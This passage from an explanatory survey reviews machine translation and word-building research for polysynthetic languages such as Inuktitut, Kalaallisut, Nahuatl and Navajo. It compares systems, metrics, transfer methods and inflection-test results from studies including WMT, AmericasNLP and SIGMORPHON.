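| Groningen | 87.5 | 72.8 |
| CUNI (Charles University) | 87.1 | 76.4 |
| Edinburgh | 85.6 | 65.0 |
| Ubiqus | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| OPPO | 65.6 | 46.8 |

On the Hansard, the human translation and the systems from SRPOL, NRC, NICT and Groningen were all in the top group, with no reliable difference between their ratings. On news, the human translation scored more than 12 points above the best system. The news ranking is less certain because the raters covered only 47 to 73 percent of the news lines for each system, compared with at least 97 percent of the Hansard lines.

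The tie on the Hansard is weaker evidence of human-level machine translation than it seems, because many of the "human translations" there are transcripts of live interpretation, produced under time pressure with no chance to revise. Careful written translations might have scored higher, as the news translations did.

The ratings also made it possible to test the metrics. On individual Hansard sentences, BLEU had essentially no rank correlation with the raters' judgements (−0.004), while chrF had a modest one (0.293). On news, the correlations were 0.233 for BLEU and 0.373 for chrF. chrF is therefore the better choice for Inuktitut, and it needs no training data. It is less reliable for choosing between good systems. Once Knowles and Lo set aside the weakest systems, most metrics, including chrF, tended to rank the remaining ones on news in the wrong order. Those systems were close in quality,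 so small errors could reverse their order.

### Why parliamentary text is easier

Parliamentary debate is full of set phrases, and about 40 percent of the sentence pairs in the Hansard training data are duplicates. Joanis and colleagues removed every pair from their test days that had already occurred on an earlier day, which shortened the test days by 44 percent on average. Without this step, much of a system's score could have come from memorisation.

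Removing exact copies leaves many near-copies, such as the opening of a session with a new date. It also leaves English sentences that had already appeared with a different translation. Knowles and Lo found 155 English sentences in the WMT test that were also in the training data, and all but the three weakest systems averaged over 90 on them. The easiest sections were lists of names and positions and the standard wording for adjourning the house, while the hardest contained longer speeches on topics such as trade qualifications.

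Repetition is only part of the explanation, though. Within the Hansard, sentences that resembled the training data more closely did not get much better ratings. Knowles and Lo attribute most of the gap between the Hansard and news to the difference in subject matter and the small amount of news available for training.

The NRC team's experiments support this. When Knowles and colleagues trained a system on the Hansard alone, its BLEU scores for translation into Inuktitut were in the mid-20s on parliamentary text and around 5 on news. They then added half of the news text that WMT had supplied for development, only about a thousand lines, and repeated it so that the Hansard would not outweigh it. The score on the other half nearly doubled. Human raters scored Ubiqus, which used extra text from news and magazines, only 1.8 points lower on news than on the Hansard, while the other systems in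 the table dropped by at least 10.

Translating into English also has an advantage unrelated to word structure. Researchers can machine-translate English text into Inuktitut and train on the resulting pairs, so the system learns to produce real English even though the Inuktitut is flawed. Knowles and colleagues did this with 2.6 million English sentences, which raised their score on held-out news from 18.0 to 25.1. They had no comparable supply of clean Inuktitut text for the other direction, so the two languages had unequal amounts of data even with a large parallel corpus.

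### GPT-5 and dedicated systems

General chat models learn from far more text than these systems, but very little of it is Inuktitut. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) compared three OpenAI models with Microsoft's Azure Translator and their own dedicated system, which has two networks, one for each translation direction. From the dimensions they give, each network has about 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. They trained the system on the Hansard, children's books, news articles and machine-translated text.

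The table shows averages over four test sets: two from the Hansard, one of news and one of children's books. The chat models received five example translations before each task. chrF++ is a version of chrF that also counts single words and pairs of words.

| System | Into English: BLEU | Into English: chrF++ | Into Inuktitut: BLEU | Into Inuktitut: chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.6 | 32.8 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
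| GPT-4.1 | 12.4 | 31.7 | 2.4 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5 | 14.8 | 35.7 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Azure Translator | 29.2 | 48.5 | 11.9 | 43.5 |
| Dedicated system | 32.8 | 51.2 | 16.3 | 45.7 |

GPT-5's BLEU scores were about half of Azure's in both translation directions. The gap was smaller on chrF++ but still large, so BLEU's harsh scoring of long words can't explain it. Parliamentary phrases can't explain it either, because GPT-5 also trailed on children's books, where it scored 12.5 BLEU into English, compared with 22.6 for Azure and 26.7 for the dedicated system.

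However, the chat models were improving quickly. GPT-5's BLEU score for translating into Inuktitut was more than three times GPT-4o's. Zamir and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5, so the gap may have narrowed since.

The dedicated system's lead over Azure is less certain. Both systems come from Microsoft, but the dedicated one used news and children's books from internal collections, and the tests on those kinds of text are internal too. Azure may not have had similar material. When translating news into English, the two scored nearly the same, at 28.5 and 28.0.

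Translation systems also seem to have little left to gain from the Hansard. On the Hansard's test days, the dedicated system scored 21.1 BLEU into Inuktitut, barely more than the 20.3 that Joanis and colleagues reported in 2020, though the two teams may not have calculated BLEU the same way.

A dedicated translator can still make a chat model more useful. When Zamir and colleagues translated Inuktitut exam questions into English before giving them to chat models, accuracy rose by 11.5 to 14.6 percentage points.

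### Greenlandic, with less text

Kalaallisut, or West Greenlandic, is related to Inuktitut and builds words in much the same way. A speaker can turn *palasi*, "priest", into *palasinngorpoq*, "he becomes a priest", or *palasinngortitsineq*, "the act of causing someone to become a priest". About 60,000 people speak Kalaallisut, and it is Greenland's sole official language, but it has much less parallel text than Inuktitut.

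Kristensen-McLachlan and Nedergård (2024) collected about 73,000 sentence pairs for *A New Benchmark for Kalaallisut-Danish Neural Machine Translation* from the website of Greenland's public broadcaster, which publishes news in both languages. The Hansard has about 18 times as many. They trained LSTMs, the older type of network, to translate into Danish with BPE vocabularies of different sizes, and compared them with two chat models given no examples.

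| System | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 5,000 BPE tokens | 16 | 32.3 |
| LSTM, 10,000 | 13 | 32.5 |
| LSTM, 30,000 | 12 | 29.9 |
| LSTM, 50,000 | 11 | 27.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 28.3 |

As with Inuktitut, small BPE vocabularies worked best, probably because each token appears more often in the training data. The small LSTMs beat the chat models on BLEU, but the LSTM with the largest vocabulary scored slightly lower than GPT-4 on chrF. These chat models are now several generations old, so we can infer little about current ones from this comparison.

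Kristensen-McLachlan and Nedergård write that experts on Greenlandic had informally agreed that its complex words made it unsuitable for current language technology. They see their results as evidence against this, but acknowledge that the translations were still far from usable. The scores may also be too high, because they drew their 1,000 test sentences at random from the whole collection. A system could therefore train on other sentences from the same article and learn its names and subject.

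Some of the errors come from the data. Kristensen-McLachlan and Nedergård, neither of whom is a native speaker, kept only articles with the same number of sentences in both languages and paired the sentences in order. If a translator split one sentence and merged two others, the article would pass this check with several wrong pairs. Journalists also wrote many of the articles in Danish first, and Greenlandic speakers have criticised the translations as too literal. A system trained on these translations learns Greenlandic that follows Danish closely, and might do worse on text originally written in Greenlandic.

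## How much carries over from high-resource languages?

Most polysynthetic languages have no corpus comparable to the Nunavut Hansard, so developers try to make up for the missing text with what a model has learned from other languages. This helps, but not much. A model trained on no text in a language does little better than guessing, and a model trained on some text becomes better at reading the language than at writing it.

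### How a model uses one language in another

Developers usually train a multilingual model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or following words in raw text from many languages. It then learns a task from labelled examples, mostly in English. Zero-shot transfer means using the model for that task in a language for which it had no labelled examples.

Transfer is possible because the same network processes all the languages. If it learns from English examples that a negation can make two sentences contradict each other, it uses the same parameters when it processes Spanish. That only helps if it represents the Spanish sentence in a similar way to an English one. Pretraining tends to make the representations similar, because "dog" and "perro" occur in similar contexts and end up with similar lists of numbers, just as "great" and "wonderful" do. Names, numbers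 and loanwords also help link the two languages, because they often have the same tokens in both.

A language that was missing from the pretraining text has only the tokens it shares with other languages, and their embeddings reflect how those languages use them. According to Shani and colleagues, converting such a language into a script that is well represented in the pretraining text can improve the model's results on it.

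### How languages compete

Sharing parameters can also hurt performance, because an adjustment that improves predictions in one language can make them worse in another, especially if the two differ strongly in structure. Researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality".

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, measured the benefit and the cost together. They trained over 10,000 small models on 252 languages. Each model had a target language, with between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of text, and most also trained on up to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages. The researchers then estimated how much extra text in the target language would have had the same effect. (The 1,989 models without added languages are the ones that Arnett and Bergen later reanalysed.)

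Training on other languages as well helped models of languages with little text about as much as having up to 33 percent more text in the language itself. It hurt models of languages with plenty of text, in some cases as much as removing over 85 percent of that text. The benefit depended mostly on how similar the languages' syntax was, and shared vocabulary added little.

Adding up to 1 billion tokens of text in other languages brought only a small gain, equivalent to having a third more text in the target language. For a language with 1 million tokens, that is another 330,000. But the researchers' models had at most 45 million parameters, which may have been too few to learn the other languages well.

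Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters. They describe a model's loss, its average prediction error in a language, as

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the effective amount of text, and *E* is the error that would remain in a perfect model. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The effective amount of text includes text in other languages:

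*D* = *S*(target text) + τ₁ × *S*(text in language 1) + τ₂ × *S*(text in language 2) + ...

Each weight τ gives the value of a token in another language relative to one in the target language. If the weight for Spanish were 0.01, for example, 100 million tokens of Spanish would be worth 1 million tokens of Nahuatl. The function *S* discounts repetition. As training repeats a corpus of *U* tokens, *S* approaches but never exceeds *U*(1 + 1/λ), where λ is another fitted constant. Repeating a small corpus therefore soon stops helping. Longpre and colleagues saw this even in Hindi and Swahili, which have far more text than any Yupik language.

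They also trained models on equal parts of two languages and compared them with models trained on one. A score of zero means the second language neither helped nor hurt. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so interference was common even between languages with the same script. Some related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, helped each other. Most of these scores are estimates, because they measured only 80 of the pairs directly.

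Adding languages hurt larger models less, which suggests that limited capacity causes much of the harm. The extra capacity needed may be modest. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 10,000 would then double the space needed. The paper still found the curse in real models, where it varied with the data, computing power and evaluation method. The proof also covers just the arrangement of a model's representations, not how much text a model needs to learn where a Nahuatl word belongs among them.

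### AmericasNLI

The main early test of zero-shot transfer to such languages is *AmericasNLI* by Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues (2021). It covers ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, five of which the researchers describe as polysynthetic: Asháninka, Aymara, Nahuatl, Rarámuri and Wixarika. The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "He told his mom he had gotten home" follows from "And he said, Mama, I'm home." Random guessing gives 33 percent accuracy.

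Translators produced up to 750 test pairs per language from the Spanish part of XNLI, an existing test in 15 languages. To check that the original labels were still correct after translation, an annotator relabelled 450 pairs in three languages. The new labels matched the originals for 76 percent of the pairs in Bribri, 82 percent in English and 72 percent in Spanish. A perfect score is therefore unrealistic, but the Bribri pairs seem about as sound as the others.

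Ebrahimi and colleagues used XLM-R, a Facebook model pretrained on 100 languages, in four ways.

- **Zero-shot:** They trained it on English examples and tested it directly.
- **Continued pretraining:** They first had it predict hidden words in raw text in the target language, then trained it on the English examples.
- **Translated training data:** They machine-translated the Spanish training examples into the target language and trained on the result.
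- **Translated test:** They trained on Spanish and machine-translated the test questions into Spanish.

The last column of the table shows results when the model saw only the hypothesis, as a check on the third method. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Language | Zero-shot | Continued pretraining | Translated training data | Translated test | Translated training data, no premise |
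|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asháninka | 37.9 | 39.5 | 42.5 | 34.7 | 43.5 |
| Aymara | 36.1 | 43.5 | 50.0 | 39.7 | 44.9 |
| Bribri | 39.7 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 40.4 | 43.7 |
| Guaraní | 39.5 | 52.4 | 58.9 | 46.6 | 47.6 |
| Nahuatl | 42.6 | 46.2 | 55.3 | 41.4 | 45.8 |
| Otomí | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 35.8 |
| Quechua | 37.2 | 61.8 | 59.9 | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| Rarámuri | 36.4 | 39.8 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 39.5 |
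| Shipibo-Konibo | 40.5 | 41.3 | 52.0 | 39.5 | 46.3 |
| Wixarika | 37.2 | 37.3 | 43.2 | 38.0 | 43.1 |
| Average | 38.5 | 43.7 | 49.1 | 40.2 | 44.2 |

Zero-shot transfer averaged 38.5 percent accuracy, compared with 74.2 percent for the same model on the 15 languages of XNLI. Guessing on 750 questions would score between about 30 and 37 percent nineteen times out of twenty, so the results for Aymara and Rarámuri are not clearly better than guessing.

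Word structure doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Bribri and Otomí, which Ebrahimi and colleagues do not describe as polysynthetic, averaged 38.7 percent, and the other eight languages averaged 38.4 percent. But all of these scores are so close to guessing that the test could hardly have revealed an effect.

Continued pretraining raised the Quechua score by 24.5 points and the Guaraní score by 13, but left the Wixarika score unchanged. Quechua and Guaraní also had the best machine translation and have the most parallel text in later collections, so the amount of available text probably explains much of the difference.

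Training on translated examples gave the best average results. This surprised Ebrahimi and colleagues because the translations were poor, scoring at most 33 out of 100 on chrF in any language. Translating the test questions instead worked much less well. The researchers suspect that a single bad translation can remove the information needed to answer a question. During training, a model can still learn something from thousands of flawed examples.

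The hypothesis-only check, which hides the premise from the model, makes the result for translated training data less impressive. People who write false statements for such datasets tend to leave clues in the wording, which a model can learn without comparing the sentences. Without the premise, the model still averaged 44.2 percent, keeping over two thirds of its lead over guessing. It did slightly better without the premise in Asháninka and about equally well in Wixarika, so there is no sign that it compared the sentences in either language. In Nahuatl, seeing the premise added 9.5 points with translated training data and 11.7 with continued pretraining, so continued pretraining may have involved at least as much understanding despite its lower score.

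A larger version of XLM-R did not improve on the best average. Both versions are small and old by current standards, so these results are better evidence about the method of transfer than about what today's models can do.

### Does a related language help more?

A related language with plenty of text should be a better source than English or Spanish. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* tested this on systems that translate from English into two Yupik languages, which are related to Inuktitut. It added the Inuktitut Hansard to the much smaller sets of Yupik Bible verses.

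The team trained one model on all three languages, tagging each sentence with the language to produce. They then continued training on one Yupik language at a time. The table shows BLEU scores.

| Target language | Trained alone | Trained with its relatives | Then trained further on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Lawrence Island Yupik | 4.4 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Central Alaskan Yup'ik | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

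Scores on YiSi-1, a metric that compares meanings instead of exact words, also rose at each step. But Schwartz and colleagues conclude that there is "still a long way to go" before the translations are useful, even as drafts for a person to correct. Further training on St. Lawrence Island Yupik also made the model worse at Central Alaskan Yup'ik, lowering its score from 5.7 to 1.9.

The gain may be small partly because the texts have so little in common. The Inuktitut and Yupik data shared less than 1 percent of their word forms, and the two Yupik languages shared less than 3 percent. This low overlap is partly due to subject matter, since one collection is parliamentary debate and the others are scripture. Counting whole words also misses any morphemes the languages share.

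The gain may not have come from the relationship between the languages. The Hansard also gave the model 1.3 million more English sentences, and every translation started from English. Adding the same number of sentence pairs in an unrelated language would have shown how much the extra English mattered. In a separate experiment on about 5,400 Bible verses, translating into St. Lawrence Island Yupik scored 4.8 BLEU from its sister language and 4.4 or 5.4 from English, depending on the English Bible used, so the sister language had no clear advantage.

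Knowing a high-resource language doesn't automatically make newer and larger models competent in a low-resource relative either. *How multilingual are multilingual LLMs?* (Sälevä and Lignos, 2026) tested several families of models on translation between Finnish and its relative Northern Sámi. None was suitable without further training, but training on even fairly small amounts of parallel text improved translation in both directions.

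### The AmericasNLP translation tasks

Since 2021, the AmericasNLP workshop has run contests in translation between Spanish and Indigenous languages. The test sentences for ten of the languages come from the same XNLI translations as AmericasNLI. Progress was quick at first. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2021 Shared Task on Open Machine Translation* (2021) reports that the best systems beat the organisers' baseline by an average of 13 chrF points.

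In 2023, Gow-Smith and Sánchez Villegas made a breakthrough by further training NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, on all the contest languages together. Other teams have struggled to beat their method. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2024 Shared Task on Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, de Gibert and colleagues, 2024) used leading systems from 2023 as baselines, and the new entries beat them in only four of eleven languages.

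*Findings of the AmericasNLP 2025 Shared Tasks on Machine Translation* (De Gibert, Pugh and colleagues, 2025) covers the most recent round of the translation task, which included 13 languages and both translation directions. The table gives the best chrF++ score for each language, whether from a team or the baseline. The sentence-pair counts exclude machine-generated pairs.

| Language | Sentence pairs for training | From Spanish | Into Spanish |
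|---|---|---|---|
| Chatino | 2,603 | 36.5 | 35.8 |
| Asháninka | 3,883 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| Bribri | 7,508 | 25.5 | 30.1 |
| Wixarika | 11,619 | 28.3 | 26.3 |
| Otomí | 13,901 | 12.8 | 20.8 |
| Rarámuri | 16,974 | 16.0 | 19.7 |
| Nahuatl | 18,638 | 22.4 | 26.4 |
| Awajun | 21,964 | 36.8 | 38.4 |
| Aymara | 30,862 | 31.2 | 35.6 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 31,313 | 25.8 | 47.8 |
| Wayuunaiki | 59,715 | 24.2 | 24.7 |
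| Guaraní | 68,218 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Quechua | 131,477 | 32.7 | 37.2 |

The baseline, again the 2023 method, scored highest in 12 of the 13 languages in each direction. The strongest team, from George Mason University, used a version of NLLB-200 with more than twice as many parameters as the baseline but trained it on each language separately. It averaged 22.0 from Spanish, compared with 27.0 for the baseline. De Gibert and colleagues take this as evidence that training on the languages together helps. That is plausible, but the baseline also used additional training data, so joint training may not explain the whole gap. A team that trained a Quechua system from scratch scored only 16.8.

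The amount of training text explains some of the differences between languages, but far from all. Chatino has the least text and nearly the highest score for translation from Spanish. Its test sentences come from Mexican court proceedings, which probably contain many set phrases, as parliamentary debates do. Wayuunaiki has 23 times as much text, but its training data include the Bible, a dictionary and the Colombian constitution, while its test sentences come mostly from *Journey to the Center of the Earth*.

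A system could also learn its training data well but fail the tests because the dialect or spelling differs. The Nahuatl training data mix several varieties and include colonial-era texts, but the test uses modern Huasteca Nahuatl. The Otomí test is in a variety with fewer than 460 speakers.

De Gibert and colleagues conclude that translation into these languages has reached a "performance plateau" with the available data. Their metric, chrF++, may miss some progress because it only partly tracks translation quality. In Guaraní, Bribri and Nahuatl, its correlation with human ratings of meaning averaged 0.54, compared with 0.40 for BLEU.

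The 2026 contest set a different task, captioning pictures of Indigenous cultures in five Indigenous languages. In *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning*, Bui, Guzmán and colleagues (2026) call the task "largely unsolved". The best captions were understandable but short on detail and cultural knowledge. The overall winner still relied on Spanish. In *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning*, Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues (2026) had one model write a Spanish caption, then prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate it, with similar translations as examples. This more than doubled the baseline's scores in Bribri, Guaraní and Orizaba Nahuatl on the development data.

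### Translation for 1,600 languages

If joint training helps 13 languages, it might also help many more. Google experimented with up to 1,000 languages in 2022. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of Meta models for over 1,600. The team enlarged the vocabulary of Llama 3, a general language model, and continued its pretraining on text in all these languages. The text included machine translations and new material that the team commissioned.

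The table compares the chrF++ scores of their 8-billion-parameter model and NLLB-200 on BOUQuET, a translation test that covers 275 languages. The scores are grouped by how much data exists for each language.

| Data for the language | NLLB-200, into English | Omnilingual MT, into English | NLLB-200, from English | Omnilingual MT, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 61.5 | 65.1 | 62.9 | 60.7 |
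| Medium | 52.4 | 53.5 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| Low | 32.1 | 38.7 | 24.6 | 30.8 |
| Very low | 25.5 | 27.6 | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| Zero | 22.7 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 12.6 |

Omnilingual MT improved most on languages with low but usable amounts of data. At the zero level, where a model depends almost entirely on transfer, it did slightly worse than NLLB-200, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did better than both, scoring 24.0 and 14.3. Training on a thousand more languages apparently did little to improve results for languages that still had no data.

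Alastruey and colleagues estimated how many languages the models understand by having them translate Bible passages from 1,560 languages into English. They scored the translations with an automatic metric that predicts human ratings on a scale up to 5. A rating of 2.5 roughly means that most sentences keep their core meaning. Omnilingual MT reached this level for 440 languages and NLLB-200 for 221. But all the models reached 3.5, which the researchers call "good", for only about 130. These counts may be too high for everyday text, because the Bible is also a major source of training text for small languages.

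Writing in these languages is harder. When translating from English, the older models scored clearly above random for only 300 to 400 languages, and Omnilingual MT for about 1,200. Scoring above random is a very low bar for success. All the models tended to answer in the wrong language. No automatic metric reliably measures grammatical accuracy in most of these languages.

In the 57 translation directions that people rated, Omnilingual MT averaged 3.4 and the strongest competing systems averaged 2.7. When translating from a high-resource language into a lower-resource one, it averaged 3.0 and the competitors 1.6, so the gain in writing lower-resource languages is real in the directions people rated.

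The main results are grouped by amount of data, not word structure, so it is hard to tell how polysynthetic languages fared as a group. Among languages of Mexico, translation from Spanish into Alacatlatzala Mixtec improved greatly, while most translations from Spanish into Tzotzil and from Purepecha into Spanish got the lowest possible rating. Two failures aren't enough to tell whether word structure, scarce text or something else caused them.

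Alastruey and colleagues also tried to improve translation for 20 of the hardest languages, including Purepecha and three Mayan languages. Further training on these languages raised Omnilingual MT's chrF++ score from 24.1 to 28.9 for translation from English. Supplying similar translations as examples worked better for translation into English, raising the score from 29.9 to 36.2. With both methods, the original Llama 3 reached only 20.1 from English and 27.9 into English, less than Omnilingual MT scored without either.

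## Can models build and analyse words they have not seen?

Models can often add a familiar ending to an unfamiliar stem, but they do much worse when a word needs a combination of grammatical features missing from their training data. This matters in polysynthetic languages because many of the words in any further text are new, roughly one in six by the estimate for Yupik. Translation scores also depend on many other abilities, so researchers test how well models build and analyse new words directly, one word at a time.

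### Four tests

| Test | What the model gets | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Turkish *guakamole* ("guacamole"), plural, dative ("to") | *guakamolelere* |
| Segmentation | Inuktitut *saviggirunnaqtutit* ("you can bring your knife") | *savi-ggi-runnaq-tutit* |
| Glossing | the same Inuktitut word | knife-bring-can-you |
| Wug test | the invented English noun *wug*, plural | *wugs* |

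In an inflection test, the model forms a word from its stem and a list of grammatical features. Segmentation divides a word into morphemes, either as written (surface segmentation) or in their dictionary forms, such as *savik* for the written *savi* (canonical segmentation). Glossing labels each morpheme. Linguists who document a language write glosses under the text, usually with abbreviations, as when Elsner and Needle gloss the ending *-tutit* as "2S" for second person singular.

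The wug test comes from a 1958 experiment by the psychologist Jean Berko. Children who had never heard of a "wug" still called two of them "wugs", so they must have known a rule, not just a list of plurals. A test with real words can't show this as clearly, because a model may have memorised the answer.

The guacamole example comes from Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2022), in *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2022 Shared Task 0*. Suppose a model has never seen a Turkish noun in the dative plural, but has seen these forms:

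- *guakamoleleri*: plural, accusative (the form for a direct object)
- *guakamoleye*: singular, dative
- *guakamolelerini*: plural, "his or her", accusative
- *guakamolelerine*: plural, "his or her", dative

Comparing the given forms shows that *-ler-* marks the plural, *-in-* the owner, *-i* the accusative and *-e* the dative, so the missing form must be *guakamole-ler-e*. Kodner and colleagues consider this a fair homework problem for an undergraduate.

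### New stems

SIGMORPHON, a group of researchers who study word forms and sounds computationally, has run inflection contests since 2016. By 2020 inflection looked nearly solved. *SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0* (Vylomova, White and colleagues, 2020) tested systems on 90 languages, and the best systems got about 90 percent of the words exactly right on average.

The organisers had assigned individual word forms to the training and test data at random, so most stems occurred in both, which makes the test easier. For example, German nouns form their plurals in several unpredictable ways. A model that has seen *Kinder* ("children") in training only has to add a regular *-n* to get the dative plural *Kindern*. Without *Kinder*, it would also have to predict which plural ending *Kind* takes.

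In *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2021) split the same data by stem, so that no stem in the test set appeared in the training set. The table shows the percentage of correct forms for three leading systems and the researchers' own simple system.

| System | Stems shared with training | New stems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpin-02 | 90 | 76 |
| CULing | 88 | 63 |
| Contest's transformer baseline | 90 | 53 |
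| Simple LSTM | 85 | 39 |
| Average | 88 | 58 |

The average score fell by 30 points, and systems that had seemed equally good differed widely. Scores fell only slightly with over 40,000 training examples, but by as much as 95 points in some languages with few examples. *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?* (2021) also concluded that shared stems had made the task look easier than it was.

Part of that drop came from differences in the training data. Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That*, point out that Goldman and colleagues compared models with different training sets, and that the new sets had 29 percent fewer stems. Payne and Kodner instead trained each model once and tested it on both familiar and new stems. Across 36 languages, accuracy was 92.2 percent on familiar stems and 80.9 percent on new ones, a drop of only 11 points.

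The smaller figure is probably too optimistic for most polysynthetic languages. Payne and Kodner estimate that the missing stems inflated the original drop by only 2.5 points on average. A bigger difference between the studies is that Payne and Kodner left out every language with fewer than 10,000 word forms in the data. Half of the languages in their study had over 1,000 stems for training, compared with 141 or fewer for half of those in the original study. They found that accuracy on new stems falls steeply when a model has seen few stems, and that it falls most for the transformer.

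### New combinations of features

Kodner and colleagues' 2022 contest tested systems separately on new stems and on new feature combinations, in 33 languages. The table shows the percentage of forms that the strongest system, from the University of British Columbia, produced correctly after training on up to 7,000 forms per language.

| | Familiar stem | New stem |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination of features | 89.5 | 85.1 |
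| New combination of features | 50.6 | 66.2 |

A new stem lowered the system's score by about 4 points if the combination was familiar, but a new combination lowered it by 39 points with a familiar stem and 19 with a new one. Oddly, the system did better when both were new than when only the combination was. The organisers suspect that this comes from how they divided the data.

Some new combinations are impossible to predict. A learner who has seen only "sit" and "sat" cannot work out that English also has "sitting". In an agglutinative language like Turkish, a model that had learned what each ending does should do much better. But in the contest's agglutinative languages, the same system fell from 89 percent on familiar combinations to 50 percent on new ones, a larger drop than across all the languages combined.

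*Morphological Inflection* (Kodner, Payne and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this with smaller training sets in Arabic, English, German, Spanish, Swahili and Turkish. Accuracy was nearly 50 points lower on new combinations of grammatical features than on familiar ones, while new stems made a difference of less than 2 points. With the larger training sets, the gap for new combinations was 80 points in English, 52 in Turkish and 36 in German. The large gap in English is understandable, but the gap should have been smaller in Turkish than in German.

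Earlier contests had mostly missed the problem because they rarely tested new combinations. Most of them drew forms at random, and when Kodner and colleagues did the same, 96 percent of the test forms had a combination that also occurred in the larger training sets. A 2018 contest was an exception. With its smallest Turkish training set, only 39.6 percent of the test words had a combination seen in training, and the best system got 39.5 percent of the test words right. These may not be the same words, but the figures suggest that the system almost never worked out a new combination.

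Tokenization can't explain these failures, because the neural systems read and write words letter by letter. Their mistakes suggest that they haven't learned some of the rules for building words. One system in the 2022 contest gave a Turkish word endings with the wrong vowels, writing *yoldurtmışım* instead of *yoldurtmuşum*. It also gave the noun *balta* ("axe") the ending for "from" when the task required the genitive ("of"). More training data might teach a model these rules, but Turkish speakers can apply them to combinations they have never heard.

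### Polysynthetic languages in the inflection tests

None of the six languages in the 2023 study is polysynthetic. The 2022 contest included Chukchi, its relative Itelmen, and Ket, a Siberian language that some linguists also class as polysynthetic. Chukchi had only 167 forms for training and 46 for testing, and 45 of the test forms had new combinations of features.

One team wrote inflection rules by hand for three of the contest's languages. The published totals imply that these rules produced 9 of the 46 Chukchi forms correctly, compared with 96 of 110 in the other two, Kholosi and Upper Sorbian. The rules may have been incomplete, or the Chukchi data may have had errors or inconsistencies. Either way, a neural network's low score on this test would be weak evidence about what neural networks can do.

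The following year's contest allows a better comparison. *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2023 Shared Task 0* (Goldman, Batsuren and colleagues, 2023) gave systems 10,000 training forms in each language and tested them on new stems. The best average accuracy of any system was 84.3 percent. The table shows the highest score any system reached in four of the languages.

| Language | Description | Best score |
|---|---|---|
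| Khaling (Nepal) | verbs agree with several participants | 99.5 |
| Swahili | over 14,000 forms per verb | 96.6 |
| Ancient Greek | fusional | 56.0 |
| Navajo | often classed as polysynthetic | 55.6 |

The best score for Navajo was lower than for any other language in the contest. A shortage of examples can't be the reason, because Navajo had as many training forms as the other languages. Having many forms per word can't be the whole reason either, because systems handled Khaling and Swahili, which also have many, almost perfectly. How predictably a language builds its forms seems to matter more than how many it has. The organisers also point out that Navajo was the only language in the contest that relies mostly on prefixes, so methods developed on other languages may suit it badly.

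Results for other polysynthetic languages vary even more. *Eeny, meeny, miny, moe. How to choose data for morphological inflection* (2022) reports accuracy of 98.6 percent for Adyghe, 93.3 percent for Aymara, which some researchers class as polysynthetic, and only 11.3 percent for Cree. The Adyghe data covered 430 stems, the Aymara data 55 and the Cree data 22. Expanding the training data with forms the model had got wrong raised accuracy in Arabic from 80.0 to 92.4 percent, but in Cree only to 13.0 percent. The number of stems may explain some of the gap between the languages, and so may the kind of word, since nouns often have far fewer forms than verbs.

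All of these contests also leave out productive derivation. They take their forms from inflection tables, which list a fixed number of forms for each stem, so a system could score 100 percent and still be unable to produce the Yupik "house" word.

### Dividing Inuktitut words

Segmentation tests can include words with derivational suffixes. In *Surface-Level Morphological Segmentation of Low-resource Inuktitut Using Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Stenlund, Myneni and Riedel (2025) used Glot500-m, a multilingual model whose pretraining data included Inuktitut syllabics. They inserted a marker at each of the *n* − 1 possible boundaries in a word of *n* characters, one at a time, and trained the model to predict whether the marker stood between two morphemes.

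The method also reduces the harm tokenization can do. No token can span the marker, so the proposed boundary always falls between tokens.

To create training data, Stenlund and colleagues ran Uqailaut, the rule-based analyser, on about 1.1 million distinct words from the Nunavut Hansard and kept the 54,138 for which it gave exactly one analysis. They trained the model on 45,231 of these and tested it on 3,102 others that were not in its pretraining data. The model divided 90 percent of the test words correctly.

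This is good evidence that the model can divide new words, but not that it can replace the analyser. The correct answers came from Uqailaut, so the score measures how often the model matches Uqailaut's analysis of words it can already analyse. Stenlund and colleagues split the training and test data by whole word, not by stem, so the test words could contain stems from the training data, as in the early inflection contests.

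They therefore also tested the model on about 1,000 frequent words that people had divided by hand. The table gives the percentage of words with every boundary correct and the F1 score for boundaries.

| Method | Words correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Glot500-m's own tokenizer | 18 | 42 |
| Fine-tuned model | 66 | 87 |
| Earlier combination of Uqailaut, a transformer and BPE | 70 | 74 |
| Uqailaut | 74 | 92 |
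| Uqailaut, with the fine-tuned model for words it can't analyse | 81 | 95 |

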